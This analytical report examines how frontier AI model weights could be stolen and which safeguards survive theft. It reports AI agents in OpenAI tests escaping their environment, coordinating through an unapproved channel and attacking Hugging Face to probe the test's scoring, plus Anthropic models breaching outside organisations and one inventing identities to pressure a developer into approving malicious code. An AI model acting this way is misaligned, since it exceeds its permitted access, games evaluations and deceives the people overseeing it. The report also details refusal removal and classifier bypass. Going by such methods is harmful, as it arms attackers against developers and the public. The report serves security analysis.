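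In each of these cases, the intruders reached systems that ordinary employees use, and the developer said or implied that the weights were elsewhere. This is consistent with a company protecting its weights better than its messages. But it is only modest evidence that the protections around the weights work, because the researchers at Hacktron and Cathedral were not trying to steal a model and had reason to stop and report what they found. A hostile intruder might have used the same access as a first step toward the weights.

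The Cathedral case also raises doubts about RAND's attacker classes. Nevo and colleagues measured attackers in people, months and dollars in 2024, when skilled people did most of the work. If agents can do in 12 hours what a team could not do in several days, a small group may be able to run operations that used to require a much larger one. Defenders can use agents too, and Cathedral's founders were skilled themselves, since the company develops cyber operations for the American government and military. But a developer that chose SL3 because it expected to face ten professionals may now face the equivalent of many more.

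### The intrusions by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, although the test environment should have kept them isolated. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack, and OpenAI revealed several days later that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an unapproved channel and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

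Models can "escape", as the title of *AISN #78* puts it, while their weights remain on the developer's servers, where the developer can shut them down. An agent escapes its test environment when it reaches computers it shouldn't be able to reach. Neither OpenAI nor METR is known to have reported self-exfiltration, in which an agent copies its own weights to an outside computer. The agents were looking for information about the test, and there is no known report that they took unreleased weights from Hugging Face, which stores private models as well as public ones.

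Anthropic disclosed similar intrusions at the end of July. Its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The targets were again other organisations, and Anthropic is not known to have lost any weights.

The intrusions still matter for the security of weights. Test environments hold some of a developer's newest models, and in these cases the barriers around them did not keep the agents in. An agent that can find a way out on its own might also help an outside attacker who gained control of it. Broadband Breakfast's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes another case from that summer, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code during a test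 by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model was very hard to divert from the attack, even after the company told it that it was on the wrong path. Such a model could deceive an AI developer's staff, which is one of the routes to the weights that RAND considered most likely to work.

### How much the lack of known thefts proves

As of autumn 2026, no theft of the weights of a leading developer's best closed model has been publicly confirmed. Reuters noted that few weight thefts are known when it reported that autumn on letters from U.S. Representative Ro Khanna. One known theft is that of NovelAI's image model, but NovelAI was a small company and its model was based on an open one. People who gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April could use the model but did not have its weights, and companies accused of distilling American models trained their own models.

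The lack of known thefts is reassuring about thieves who would publish a model, but much less so about spies, who would keep it private. According to Nevo and colleagues, most long-running intrusions by capable groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts they consulted said that the vast majority of the state operations they know of never become public.

A short calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose that, before looking at the public record, someone puts the chance that a state has stolen a leading model at 30 percent, and thinks that such a theft would stay secret 80 percent of the time. Having seen no report of a theft, that person should now put the chance at

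$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7} \approx 0.26$$

The estimate falls only from 30 to about 26 percent, but it would fall to about 4 percent if the theft had a 90 percent chance of becoming public. The 30 percent starting figure is arbitrary, and nothing in the public record justifies a confident estimate either way.

There are also reasons to think such thefts have been rare. Until recently, a stolen model lost much of its value within a year or so as better ones appeared, and spies could often get what they wanted by stealing research documents or paying to use the model. A state that stole a checkpoint would also have to hide that fact while using it. These reasons become weaker as models become more useful for cyberattacks and weapons research.

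When OpenAI or Anthropic says that an intruder did not reach the weights, the statement is useful evidence, because the company has records that outsiders cannot see and a false statement could harm it, especially if it is preparing to sell shares to the public. But the statement covers only an intruder the company has already detected. It cannot rule out a theft that left no trace in the company's records, or one that nobody has noticed yet.

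## Which safeguards a stolen copy carries

A thief who copies a model's weights gets only the safeguards that training put into them. The developer's filters, monitoring and account checks run on its servers and stay there. How much work the thief has left depends on which version of the model they copied.

### Four versions of one model

A developer may hold a base model, a helpful-only model, a refusal-trained model and a release version.

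| Version | What the thief would have to remove | What else the thief would need |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nothing | Training to follow instructions |
| Helpful-only | Little or nothing | Nothing |
| Refusal-trained | Refusals | Nothing |
| Release version | Refusals; the external safeguards stay behind | Nothing |

Stanford's Alpaca project trained a small base model to follow instructions for less than $600. Turning a leading model's stolen base checkpoint into a finished model in 2026 would probably cost more, because such models get much of their skill at long programming and research tasks from later training. The thief would have to repeat some of that training and might never match the developer's own version.

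A helpful-only model is the most convenient to steal because it is ready to use, though traces of refusal can remain. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the helpful-only version sometimes considered refusing or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or potentially harmful biology tasks. A little fine-tuning would probably remove these traces.

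A thief has to tamper with a refusal-trained model to remove its refusals, but usually very little. Hossain and colleagues removed the refusals of a 70-billion-weight Llama model with 64 examples. The release version normally has the same weights as the last refusal-trained checkpoint and differs only in the software around it.

### What stays on the developer's servers

Two Anthropic releases show how much of a model's protection can lie outside the weights. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model as Fable 5 for the general public and as Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for approved partners. It did the same in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September pair describes them as two configurations "sharing identical model weights".

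The main difference is the classifiers, which Anthropic describes as separate AI systems that check for misuse. When someone asks Fable 5 about hacking, biology or chemistry, or appears to be distilling it, the classifiers pass the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. Without them, the same weights produced Anthropic's best cyber results up to that time.

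The classifiers are hard to defeat from outside. More than 1,000 hours of testing in an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak (a method that reliably gets harmful requests past the safeguards), although the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one. A thief with the weights wouldn't need a jailbreak and could run the model without the classifiers, so stealing Fable 5.1 would amount to stealing Mythos 5.1.

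Anthropic also keeps records of all traffic to these models for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests, but it would have no records of what a thief did on private computers. The standing instructions that Anthropic adds to conversations on its website are another external safeguard. Anthropic found that they improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, but a thief could leave them out.

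The thief would still have to remove Mythos 5.1's refusal training. Anthropic reports that the model refused malicious programming and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, although it also writes at one point that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards". Mythos 5.1 is therefore a refusal-trained model with fewer external safeguards, and Anthropic made a separate helpful-only version for tests.

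### Evidence for versions with fewer safeguards

Developers make less protected versions of their models because refusals make it harder to measure what a model can do. If a model refuses a question about pathogens, testers can't tell whether it could have answered. For expert tests of biological and chemical risk, Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 from an earlier point in training. Anthropic did not compare this version directly with the final model but expected its dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. If so, a thief would give up little dangerous capability by stealing it instead of the final model.

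OpenAI also tests models with reduced safeguards. During one such test in July, its models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) says the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, had "reduced cyber refusals" and ran without the classifiers it uses in its public service, because it wanted to measure their maximum ability. The public version of Sol has more protection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the model "High" for both cyber risk and biological and chemical risk, and says OpenAI fitted its safeguards to those abilities.

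OpenAI's account does not explain how it reduced the refusals. It may have trained a separate version or given the ordinary one different instructions. Only a separately trained version would create a less protected checkpoint that someone could steal. The prototype is a clearer case. OpenAI never intended to release it, and after the attack "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". OpenAI evidently kept the model, but a thief would also need the encryption key to use it.

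Outside testers also use less protected versions. OpenAI has disclosed incidents at two testing partners that ran its models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic gives evaluators versions with and without training against harmful behaviour. Neither company says that these testers receive the weights, and the testers could work through an online service instead. None of this evidence shows where the developers keep the less protected versions or how well they guard them.

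In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in biological and chemical weapons work, although it placed the model below its threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. It also said that a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of obtaining those abilities if it tried hard, for example by stealing the weights, but it did not think such states were prioritizing this. The admission that theft could succeed is credible because a company has commercial reasons to make its security sound better.

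### Whether a safeguard must last for ever

Because refusals are so easy to remove and external safeguards stay behind when weights are stolen, a developer might try to build a durable safeguard into a closed model. In *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, Metta, Chang and colleagues (2024) consider this hopeless for models that could greatly help someone build weapons or mount cyberattacks. They cite an experiment in which researchers bypassed the refusals of Meta's Llama 2 by renting one graphics processor for about $200. Even if a safeguard resisted all known methods, they argue, thieves would probably invent new ones. A leak would therefore be disastrous unless the safeguard was virtually certain never to fail, and they call the search for such a safeguard "quixotic". They conclude that developers must keep the weights from getting out at all.

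Metta and colleagues are right that the developer has to choose a safeguard before the theft and cannot repair the stolen copy, while the thief can wait for better methods. The history of TAR supports this, since Qi and colleagues broke TAR by changing how the attacker's training run started.

But they hold safeguards to a stricter standard than security. They want the chance of weights leaving a company to be "vanishingly small", which allows for some risk, whereas they want a safeguard that never fails. A developer can combine two imperfect protections. If there is a 5 percent chance that someone steals a model, and a 60 percent chance that the thief can then remove its safeguard, the chance of an unprotected copy is

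$$0.05 \times 0.6 = 0.03$$

In this invented example, the safeguard cuts the risk from 5 to 3 percent even though it fails more than half the time. The second figure should be much higher for a thief with a state's resources, but an imperfect safeguard can still reduce the risk.

Li and colleagues offer a more useful standard, which they developed for open-weight models. They first specify a class of attacks, $\mathfrak{A}$. An attack $\mathcal{A}$ from that class succeeds against a model with weights $\theta$ if, on average,

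$$\text{Perf}_{\mathcal{F}}(\mathcal{A}(\theta)) > \epsilon_f \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Perf}_{\mathcal{R}}(\mathcal{A}(\theta)) > \epsilon_u$$

Here $\text{Perf}_{\mathcal{F}}$ is the model's performance on the forbidden subject and $\text{Perf}_{\mathcal{R}}$ is its performance on everything else. $\epsilon_f$ is the highest performance on the forbidden subject that the developer will accept, and $\epsilon_u$ is the lowest performance on everything else that would make the altered model worth having. The defence meets the standard if no attack in the class succeeds and the defence lowers the model's ordinary performance by no more than a fixed amount.

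This standard replaces "never" with a testable claim. But it averages over the random differences between runs of an attack, and a thief can run the attack several times and keep the best result. Even without changing how the training run started, Qi and colleagues got each of three attacks on TAR to succeed at least once in five runs. The standard also covers only the attacks in the class, not the unknown methods that concern Metta and colleagues.

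A limited safeguard is worth having if it costs the thief enough to remove. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack on a filtered model took about 34 processor-hours, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 an hour. Suppose a thief needed an attack 100 times as long on a model 100 times as large. That would take

$$34 \times 100 \times 100 = 340{,}000$$

processor-hours, or about $1 million. This is as much as RAND's rough limit for an entire operation by a criminal group, and a tenth of its limit for a leading state-sponsored group. The real cost could be much lower, because larger models often learn from fewer examples. Still, a durable safeguard of that strength could matter a great deal against criminals and rather little against states.

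Tamper resistance would also matter less if the thief published the copy, because only one person would have to do the tampering and could then publish the altered model for everyone else.

### Filtering the training data of a closed model

Data filtering leaves a thief less to unlock, which weakens the assumption by Metta and colleagues that a thief can unlock "any and all underlying capabilities" of a model. O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtering could withstand far more fine-tuning than safeguards added later, and developers can use their method without publishing the weights.

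Anthropic's researchers tried a similar approach in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They used a classifier to find documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed them, and trained new models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Since guessing would score 25 percent, the filter removed about a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

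$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

The filter did little or no harm to the models' ordinary abilities, but it left two-thirds of the measured knowledge, a much weaker result than O'Brien and colleagues reported.

Anthropic says it filtered the training data for Mythos 5.1 but mentions only general methods, such as removing duplicates and classifying documents. The model still knows a lot about viruses. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, on which human experts averaged 0.221. A thief who stripped its refusals could use that knowledge.

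Removing that knowledge would hurt legitimate users. A developer can lift a classifier for one laboratory and keep it for everyone else, but it can't give that laboratory knowledge the model never learned. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it planned to let selected biology researchers use the model without the biology safeguards. It said its own protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with the model, and nine of 14 protein targets had produced strong candidates. These are a company's claims about its own product, but they explain why it would hesitate to filter out biology.

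A narrow filter could keep much of a model's ability in protein design, because the documents most useful to a weapons maker are a small part of the subject. But some abilities can't be removed by filtering out a subject. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Its models did better than specialised protein models, without training for that task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and deleting documents about weapons wouldn't remove it.

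Filtering the training data would probably work even less well against cyberattacks. A model learns to find software flaws largely by learning to understand software, an ability most customers pay for. Fable 5.1 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, and Anthropic sells a security product that runs on Mythos 5.1. Removing hacking manuals from the training data might make a stolen model somewhat less convenient to use for attacks, but the model would keep most of its skill.

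A developer could train two models, a filtered one for the public and an unfiltered one for approved users. Only the filtered model would have to run on the many servers needed for public use, so a thief could find the unfiltered one in fewer places. Early figures for Fable 5 suggest that most customers would hardly notice the difference, since more than 95 percent of sessions never triggered the new classifiers. But few companies would pay to develop a leading model twice to insure against theft.

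### Storing dangerous knowledge apart

Gradient routing is an attempt to get both models from one training run. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced it in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In ordinary training, any document can change any weight. Gradient routing sets aside some of the weights for a chosen subject and controls which documents can change them. In its simplest form, each training step changes weight $\theta_i$ as follows:

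$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, m_i(x)\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the model's error on document $x$, the derivative gives the direction to move the weight to increase that error, and $\eta$ is the step size. The mask $m_i(x)$ is 1 if the document may change the weight and 0 otherwise. For a document about viruses, the mask could be 1 for the weights set aside for virology and 0 for the rest. After training, the developer deletes those weights to make the public version and keeps a complete copy for approved users.

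Cloud and colleagues tested the idea on a model with 0.7 billion weights. They chose 20 tokens associated with virology and routed what the model learned from them to 80 internal units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units made the model worse at predicting virology text, even when the researchers excluded the 20 tokens from the measurement. Related knowledge had evidently collected in those units even though no one had labelled it.

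Nobody can label a whole training collection accurately. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the model learns from it. With gradient routing, the weights set aside for the dangerous subject tend to absorb much of what the model learns from a missed document, because they already handle that subject.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) developed this further with Selective Gradient Masking, which handles three groups of documents differently. Documents on the dangerous subject change only the set-aside weights. When the model trains on clearly harmless documents, the set-aside weights are off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled documents can change all the weights.

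The researchers used biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, their method removed knowledge of biology with less loss of other knowledge than either filtering or the original form of gradient routing. Restoring the biology knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did with RMU, a standard method for suppressing knowledge after training.

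A sevenfold improvement over RMU is real, but RMU is easy to undo, so the baseline is low. Nobody has publicly shown that the method works on a model worth stealing. The model tested was hundreds or thousands of times smaller than a leading one, and separating biology from the rest of an encyclopedia is easier than separating dangerous virology from useful virology.

Li and colleagues' tests of older suppression methods suggest why the separation has to happen during training. The researchers suppressed facts about invented authors in Qwen3.5-2B, then scored how much of the answers the model could reproduce on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.032 to 0.257 after suppression with RMU, and from 0.112 to 0.326 with NPO.

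They next tried to predict where that learning would take place. They taught a disposable copy a few of the facts, ranked its internal units by how much they changed, and compared this ranking with one from a later attack that used different facts. The two matched fairly well, with a correlation of 0.617. But when they blocked the attack from changing the model through the top 10 percent of units in each layer, the attack still achieved about three-quarters of its original gain. A model that had ordinary training can evidently learn about a subject through many different units, so blocking the most obvious ones is not enough. Li and colleagues' own defence goes further than this experiment, but it also works on a finished model and doesn't collect the knowledge in weights that a developer could store elsewhere.

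### What separate storage would do against a thief

Suppose a developer did manage to put dangerous knowledge into 1 percent of a 2-terabyte model. A thief who took only the other 99 percent would have a very capable assistant without that knowledge and would have to teach it the missing subject. To avoid this, the thief would need both parts. If the chance of stealing the main part is $q_1$, and the chance of then getting the smaller part is $q_2$, the chance of getting the complete model is

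$$P(\text{complete}) = q_1 q_2$$

If $q_1$ is 10 percent and $q_2$ is 20 percent, their product is 2 percent. But $q_2$ could be much higher if the same employees or passwords gave access to both parts, so storing them in separate folders on one network would add almost no protection.

The smaller part is also harder to protect with a limit on outgoing data. At 10 gigabytes a day, copying out the main part without compression would take 198 days, but copying out the 20 gigabytes of dangerous knowledge would take only two. The developer would have to protect the smaller part another way, such as keeping it on a few machines with no outside connection. That conflicts with serving approved users, because a server needs both parts to answer their questions. Storing the parts separately can reduce the number of servers that hold the complete model, but some must hold it for as long as the developer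 offers it.

### Testing and earlier checkpoints

A durable safeguard also requires more testing. Besides checking how the protected model behaves, the developer has to attack it with many methods and settings, as Hossain and colleagues did with open models, because a thief would alter it. The developer then has to compare the results with a version that has the dangerous ability. Companies have little time for this. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Axios in *AI's alarming new skill* that outside testers used to get about five weeks with a model before its release and now sometimes get as little as five days.

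The comparison requires an unprotected version of the model. Anthropic needed a helpful-only model to find out how much Mythos 5 could help with weapons, and a developer that used gradient routing would need the complete model for the same purpose. Deleting these versions after testing would reduce the risk of theft but make it harder to repeat a test or investigate a problem later.

The method of protection also determines which stolen checkpoints would carry the safeguard. Both of Anthropic's 2026 system cards mention snapshots from various points in training. If a developer added tamper resistance at the end, every earlier snapshot would lack it, and a thief who took one from shortly before that step would have nearly the same model. Gradient routing has a similar problem, since each snapshot contains the dangerous weights until someone deletes them. Filtering is better in this respect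 because no snapshot was trained on the removed documents. Even a helpful-only version made from one would lack the knowledge, unless someone restored it for a test.

Filtering therefore looks like the most useful safeguard in case a closed model is stolen, at least for specialised biological knowledge that few customers need. A developer that adopted it would still have to guard its existing unfiltered models for as long as they were worth stealing.

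## Who can use a copied model, and for how long

Anyone with suitable hardware can run a public copy of a model. Only the thief and the thief's chosen partners benefit from a private copy, though they may use it for more serious purposes. The thief's motive largely determines whether stolen weights become public.

### Why a state might keep the weights secret

Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists motives for theft. One is to get a model that a developer uses internally but hasn't released, which would be valuable if the model speeds up AI research. If it made research five times faster, a country that had fallen behind could copy it and speed up its own research by a similar amount. Publishing the weights would give competitors the same benefit.

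Cyber operations are another reason for secrecy. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a U.S. congressional commission that China had few reasons to steal AI until recently, but that leading models were starting to offer a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. He added that China would have to steal Claude Mythos Preview to learn what it could do, because Anthropic had not made it generally available. That overstates the need to steal the model, since a group of outsiders got access to Mythos that same month without taking the weights. But they had to hide their activity from Anthropic, and a state planning attacks would prefer a copy that nobody else can monitor.

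Publication would also reveal the theft. Banerjee points out that the developer would probably tighten its security in response, so the thief might get only one chance. Banerjee wouldn't be surprised, though, if capable attackers had many.

A state could sell the weights privately instead. Banerjee suggests another government might pay more than $100 million, but he doubts the weights are worth that much when open-weight models are only a few months behind. A buyer could also learn the model's design from the weights but little about how the developer trained it, so the buyer would not know how to build the next one. The seller could not stop a buyer from passing the file on.

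Selling access to the model would keep the weights private, but Banerjee doubts this would be profitable either. A state such as Russia lacks the processors to compete with OpenAI on price. If the stolen model were better than anything on the market, he expects the developer would release its own best model and win the customers back. This argument is convincing for ordinary customers, but less so for people OpenAI would ban, who might pay extra for a model with no filters and no records.

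### What criminal groups would gain

Criminals already hijack companies' accounts with model providers and resell the access, a practice that Google's investigators call LLMJacking (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Some victims were billed more than $100,000 in a day, and some lost as much as $1 million in total. Certain groups now specialise in breaking into accounts and pass them to others to sell.

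This business needs stolen passwords rather than stolen weights, and the victim pays for the processors. But the provider's filters still apply, and the provider can close the account. A criminal group with a private copy of the weights could avoid both problems but would have to find its own hardware. It would also have good reason not to publish the weights, because customers who could download the model would have less need to pay for it. The group could instead threaten to publish them unless the developer paid, as ransomware groups do with stolen documents.

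Criminals reached some model weights in October 2026, when they twice broke into systems used by Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. Investigators blamed the first breach on a well-known group that hacks for money. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that Fireworks confirmed unauthorised access to incomplete model weights belonging to some customers. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report, refers instead to "partially created" models. The difference affects whether the weights are usable, because an unfinished checkpoint will run but a few files from a larger set will not.

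Nobody has reported that these weights belonged to a leading closed model, or that the criminals sold or published them. The case shows that financially motivated hackers can reach model files at a hosting company, but not that these hackers set out to steal models. They may have been more interested in passwords and billing data.

### Why someone might publish

A thief who believes AI models should be free might publish the weights. Banerjee considers this possible but unlikely, because such activists would struggle to break into a leading developer. His argument works for outsiders but doesn't cover employees or approved recipients, and people with permission to hold the weights probably caused the LLaMA and Miqu leaks.

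A government might publish a stolen model for strategic reasons. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that China distributes open-weight models to make other countries depend on it. Lohn likewise thinks China is competing for reach by offering free models good enough to undercut American services. Publishing a stolen American model would undercut those services too.

But an anonymous upload would not make anyone dependent on a Chinese company. If the company published the model under its own name, the original developer could probably identify it. Banerjee suggests a developer could train its model to give a particular response to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on a suspected copy. He thinks the diplomatic consequences of exposure would deter most states from publishing. A government that wanted to use a stolen model in secret would also be giving the model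 to its rivals if it published it.

A more attractive option would be to keep the stolen model private and use it to train another one. The distillation campaigns described earlier had to work around Claude's refusals and usage limits, neither of which would restrict someone with the weights. The new model would have different weights, so tests for copies would not identify it. A company could publish it as its own work, giving the public a better open-weight model without leaking the stolen one, and the public might never learn how it was made.

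### The hardware a copy needs

A model needs enough memory for its weights and for the text it is processing. The total is roughly

$$M = \frac{N b}{8} + u\,t\,k$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $b$ is the number of bits per weight. Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. In the second term, $u$ is the number of conversations the model handles at once, $t$ is the length of each in tokens, and $k$ is the memory per token.

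At 4 bits each, a trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes. Data centres commonly use processors with 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes at least seven of them. The table applies the same calculation to other models. Its figure of 2.8 trillion weights for Moonshot's Kimi K3 comes from Tunguz, an investor who follows open models.

| Model | Weights | Size at 4 bits each | 80-gigabyte processors needed for the weights |
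|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest LLaMA, 2023 | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 1; a home graphics card is enough |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 405 billion | 203 GB | 3 |
| A model with a trillion weights | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |

Servers often hold eight of these processors, which leaves 140 gigabytes of working memory once the trillion-weight model is loaded. If each token took 100 kilobytes, a conversation of 100,000 tokens would take 10 gigabytes, and the server could handle 14 at once. This is only an illustration, because memory per token varies widely between designs. One server could be plenty for a small group of hackers but far too little for a public service.

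At an assumed price of $3 an hour per processor, eight processors would cost $24 an hour, or about $17,500 for a month of continuous use. That is a lot for a hobbyist but little for a criminal group that could afford the theft. A user with a single task could rent the server for an afternoon. Someone with less money who can tolerate much slower answers can also keep most of the weights in ordinary computer memory, or even on a disk.

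Renting computing power may get harder. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A thief who rents also risks the cloud company noticing what is running. Criminals may steal the computing power as well as the weights. After the second Fireworks breach, the intruders ran an unauthorised workload on the company's development machines.

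These costs are no lower for a stolen model than for a comparable open one. A tamper-resistant open model with a trillion weights needs the same seven processors, because the safeguard changes the values of the weights without adding more. A model costs less to run if it is smaller or uses fewer of its weights for each token, whether it was stolen or openly released.

A leak in 2026 could be less useful to hobbyists than the LLaMA leak was. They could run the smallest LLaMA within days, but few own a server that can hold a trillion weights. They also now have better models that they can use legally. RedMonk (2026) reports that a Llama model with 7 billion weights scored 15 percent on the GSM8K mathematics test in July 2023, while an open model with 8 billion scored 93 percent in May 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for a home graphics card match the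 performance of the best models within a year.

An individual would mainly gain freedom from the developer's oversight. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Nobody could ban a person who ran a copy of the same model on rented processors.

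Legitimate companies sometimes want unrestricted models too. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the safeguards on closed Claude models blocked parts of Hugging Face's investigation, so the company used open-weight models. A business like that has little reason to risk a lawsuit by using stolen weights when it can legally download open ones.

### Why a public copy is hard to withdraw

Meta's takedown notices did not stop the LLaMA torrent, which had no central host to receive them. A torrent depends on seeders, people who have the complete file and keep sharing it.

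If each of $n$ seeders is online a fraction $a$ of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is online at a given moment is

$$1-(1-a)^n$$

With one seeder who is online half the time, the file is available half the time, and with seven such seeders it is available more than 99 percent of the time. Even when nobody is sharing the file, anyone who kept a copy can share it again years later, so a dead torrent doesn't prove that the weights are gone.

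Some people wanted a stronger guarantee that LLaMA would stay available. ITPro's *Calls for AI models to be stored on Bitcoin gain traction* describes a developer's proposal to distribute LLaMA and Alpaca by torrent and then write them into Bitcoin's public ledger, which many thousands of computers store. The ledger grows by at most about 4 megabytes every ten minutes. At 4 bits per weight, the smallest LLaMA would take up all of that space for about six days, and a trillion-weight model would take it up for more than two years. A torrent link would be easy to store there, but it would be useless unless somebody still had the files.

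Several torrent archives for AI models were operating in 2026. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises links that "can never be taken down" and says more than 669,000 models are eligible. 0dev's *Torrenting emerges as a legal, decentralized alternative for downloading AI models* mentions two more archives, Hugging Bay and llama.garden. These archives list openly released models, not stolen ones. Pirate Face only accepts models already on Hugging Face, and the trending models it turns into torrents have permissive licences.

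The archives still show that people have the tools to distribute very large models without a central host. One torrent on Pirate Face contains DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which at 765 gigabytes is larger than a trillion-weight model stored at 4 bits per weight. For every file, the site also publishes a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, so that users can confirm they have an exact copy. Once someone had authenticated a leaked model, everyone else could use its checksums to recognise true copies.

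The claim that these torrents will last forever is much weaker. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had only one seeder, while a popular 91-megabyte model had seven. Pirate Face also lets users download straight from Hugging Face, so the torrents have not yet been the only source. A leaked leading model would probably attract far more seeders, because people couldn't get it anywhere else and would expect it to disappear.

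Altered versions make a leaked model even harder to withdraw, as they probably did with NovelAI's. People would soon quantise, fine-tune and merge a leaked language model and share the results under other names. The checksums of these versions would not match the original's, and some users would not know where the weights came from.

A private copy is easier to contain in principle, since police could seize the thief's computers, but this won't work against a foreign government. A private copy can also become public if someone steals it from the thief. The US National Security Agency lost control of some of its hacking tools, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in 2016 and 2017.

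### How quickly a stolen model loses its lead

A thief can improve a stolen model somewhat with further training or better software around it. But other developers keep releasing better models, and eventually anyone can download one as capable as the stolen one.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It measures this with an index that combines many tests. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This average over several models is more reliable than a comparison of any two, because individual scores are uncertain. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with an error range of 148 to 159, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, with a range of 155 to 166.

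In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found a similar lag for hacking. AISI gave models up to five attempts at each of 70 tasks that tested particular skills. The open-weight GLM-5.2, released by Z.AI in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

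AISI gives less weight to the simulated attack, partly because it had fewer such tests. Its overall estimate of the lag, four to seven months, is shorter than the six to ten months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. But AISI warns that the result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In October, Epoch put the lag in cyber ability at six to seven months, using the newer GLM-5.3.

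Suppose open models stay $L$ months behind. If a thief has a working copy of the best closed model $a$ months after its release, the copy stays ahead of open models for about

$$A = L - a$$

months. With a lag of four months, a copy obtained on the day of release keeps its lead for four months, and one obtained a month later keeps it for three. For an unreleased model, $a$ is negative, so a copy obtained three months before release stays ahead for seven months. A slow transfer uses up this time. If the 200-day transfer described earlier began on the day of release, open models would have caught up before it finished.

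The calculation depends on the lag staying constant. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows why measuring the lag against earlier closed models can mislead. On the index it uses, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60. If that closed model made an unusually large jump, open models might need much longer than 3.4 months to gain those nine points.

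The lag may also be longer than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to well-known tests. The analysis also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse. If the factor of two is right, Epoch's four-month lag would become almost eight months.

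Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, adds that the standard comparisons use simple set-ups that lack the programming tools models learn to use during training. A thief could build better tools around a stolen model, but users of open models could do so too, and it isn't clear who would gain more.

The estimates suggest that a leading model stolen around its release would stay ahead of downloadable models for four to eight months. AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare before attackers can download similar abilities without the same safeguards. Defenders lose that time against one attacker if the stolen copy stays private, and against all attackers if it leaks. Other developers could also use a leaked model to improve their own.

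### Why an old copy can still be dangerous

A model keeps its abilities when competitors surpass it. If a harmful task needs a fixed level of ability, a copy that reaches that level can help with the task for as long as someone can run it.

Epoch reported a possible example in October 2026. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's source code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks, triggered by a single click, on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. It would keep this ability even after better models were released.

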